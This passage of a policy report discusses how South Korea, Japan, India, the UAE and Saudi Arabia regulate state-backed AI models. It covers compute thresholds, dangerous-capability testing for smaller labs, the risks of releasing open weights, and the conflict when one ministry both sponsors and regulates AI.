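### What the law requires

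South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is the strictest law in the five countries. Developers of the most powerful models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, prepare for safety incidents and report to the science ministry. The implementing decree limits these duties to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and also meet conditions on how advanced and how risky they are.

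None of the models in the national competition is likely to come near that figure. Training Solar Open 2 took about a ninetieth of it. Even if a team ran its 1,000 government chips at 40 percent of peak speed for six months, it would reach only a seventh of it. The European Union presumes systemic risk at a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, which such a team could just pass.

South Korea's planned frontier programme may soon produce a state-backed model that the country's own law covers. Even if its ten thousand chips were no faster than B200s, running them for 180 days at 40 percent utilisation would perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the law's computing threshold. The new Vera Rubin chips should be considerably faster. Low utilisation, however, can keep a developer below the threshold. At the 7 percent implied by Upstage's figures, the same number of B200s would reach only a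 quarter of it over the same period.

The penalties are mild. Fines go up to 30 million won (about $22,000), and the ministry has promised not to impose any for at least the first year. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues note that California's law requiring frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, imposes no fines. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice, and it requires companies to cooperate. India's IT ministry published guidelines in November 2025 that rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have charters and ethical principles for AI, but by the end of 2025 neither had a general AI law requiring tests for dangerous capabilities. The strictest outside requirements on Gulf companies come from the US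 government and concern who uses AI chips rather than what models trained on them can do.

South Korea, Japan and India each have a national AI safety institute that does research and gives advice but cannot block a model's release. In 2025 the Japanese and Korean institutes joined several others in testing two Western open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Telugu. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. National institutes are well placed to find such weaknesses, and the obvious next step would be to run the same tests on the models their own governments pay for.

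### Do weaker models need lighter safeguards?

The case for lighter safeguards is that a model below the frontier adds little danger, because anyone who wants help with a cyber attack can already download a Chinese model that outscores every model in the Korean competition. Expensive trials would also take a much larger share of a small lab's budget than of OpenAI's. Motif, for example, had fewer than 30 employees when it built its best model.

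This is a good argument about today's models, but it won't hold indefinitely, because the leading models keep improving while the difficulty of making a given pathogen stays roughly the same. A lab that is always a year behind the leaders will reach any fixed level of danger a year after they do. On one test of software repair, the best Korean models of July 2026 matched American models from between May and September 2025. OpenAI had made its "on the cusp" remark about a system released before those American models. Skill at repairing software doesn't reliably predict skill in biology, and Motif's model did badly on hard science questions, so the Korean models may well be harmless in this respect, but only a test can show it.

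METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for smaller developers, offers a sensible compromise. The developer runs cheap tests with deliberately low thresholds on each of its most capable models, and checks that it has not trained them on unusual amounts of biological data. It needs to do little else while the results stay below the thresholds, but once a model exceeds any of them, the full set of frontier measures applies.

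The American start-up Magic promised to introduce a full system of dangerous-capability tests once one of its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Sarvam 105B scored 71.7 on a later version of that benchmark. This suggests that some state-backed models have already reached the point at which a cautious small company would have started testing for dangerous capabilities. It does not show that Sarvam's model is dangerous, because the benchmark versions differ and Magic specialised in programming.

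### Do open weights need stronger ones?

Most of the models in this group are open-weight. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor for misuse, close accounts and fix weaknesses quickly, but a developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Users can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

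The refusal rates that MBZUAI and LG report are of limited use because anyone can modify the models. OpenAI's framework, in METR's extracts, calls for fine-tuning the model during testing if the company intends to release the weights. A state-backed lab should do the same before it releases weights, because it can't recall them afterward.

Open release has safety benefits too. Outsiders could search K2 Think's training data for test questions only because the data were public, and researchers can look for dangerous abilities in the same way. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, called frontier open models "essential" when the company joined an alliance started by Nvidia (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). The benefits are largest for models with modest abilities. If a model can really help build a weapon, the benefits would have to outweigh the risk of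 releasing it, because nobody can undo the release.

South Korea will probably be the first to face the choice of whether to publish the weights of a model from its frontier programme. The government will be tempted to publish them if it wants Korean companies to build on the model. It would be better to decide now which test results would rule out publication.

### The state as sponsor and regulator

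A government that has paid for a model wants it to succeed, and may not want to hear that it is unsafe. All five countries have this conflict in some form:

| Country | Role as sponsor | Role as regulator or safety adviser |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The science ministry supplies chips and plans to buy shares | The same ministry receives the safety reports the law requires |
| UAE | Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 | He also chairs the state's AI council |
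| Saudi Arabia | The state owns Humain; its data and AI authority began ALLAM | The same authority issues the kingdom's AI ethics principles |
| India | The IT ministry subsidises Sarvam and may own shares in it | The same ministry wrote the AI guidelines |
| Japan | The economy ministry subsidises model developers | The safety institute sits in an agency under that ministry |

Japan has seen how things can go wrong when one ministry both promotes and regulates a technology. Until 2012, its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster, the government moved regulation to an independent authority. AI models have caused nothing comparable, and today's Japanese models are unlikely to. But it is easier to separate promotion from regulation before a ministry has invested billions.

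State sponsorship can also make safety easier to enforce. South Korea's ministry could require a dangerous-capability test without a new law by making it a condition for receiving chips, as it did with training from scratch. A team that refused would lose its place. Private developers also have conflicts of interest, since their investors want the model released. Whether sponsorship helps or hurts safety depends mostly on whether the ministry uses this power, and so far it has awarded far more points for usability than for safety.

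The simplest remedy is for someone else to test the models and publish the results. A Korean model could go to the Japanese or British institute, for example, and an Emirati one to a university with no stake in it. Money is not much of an obstacle. Six months of chips for a single Korean team cost about $30 million, and one percent of that, $300,000, would pay for a lot of benchmark testing and perhaps a small trial.
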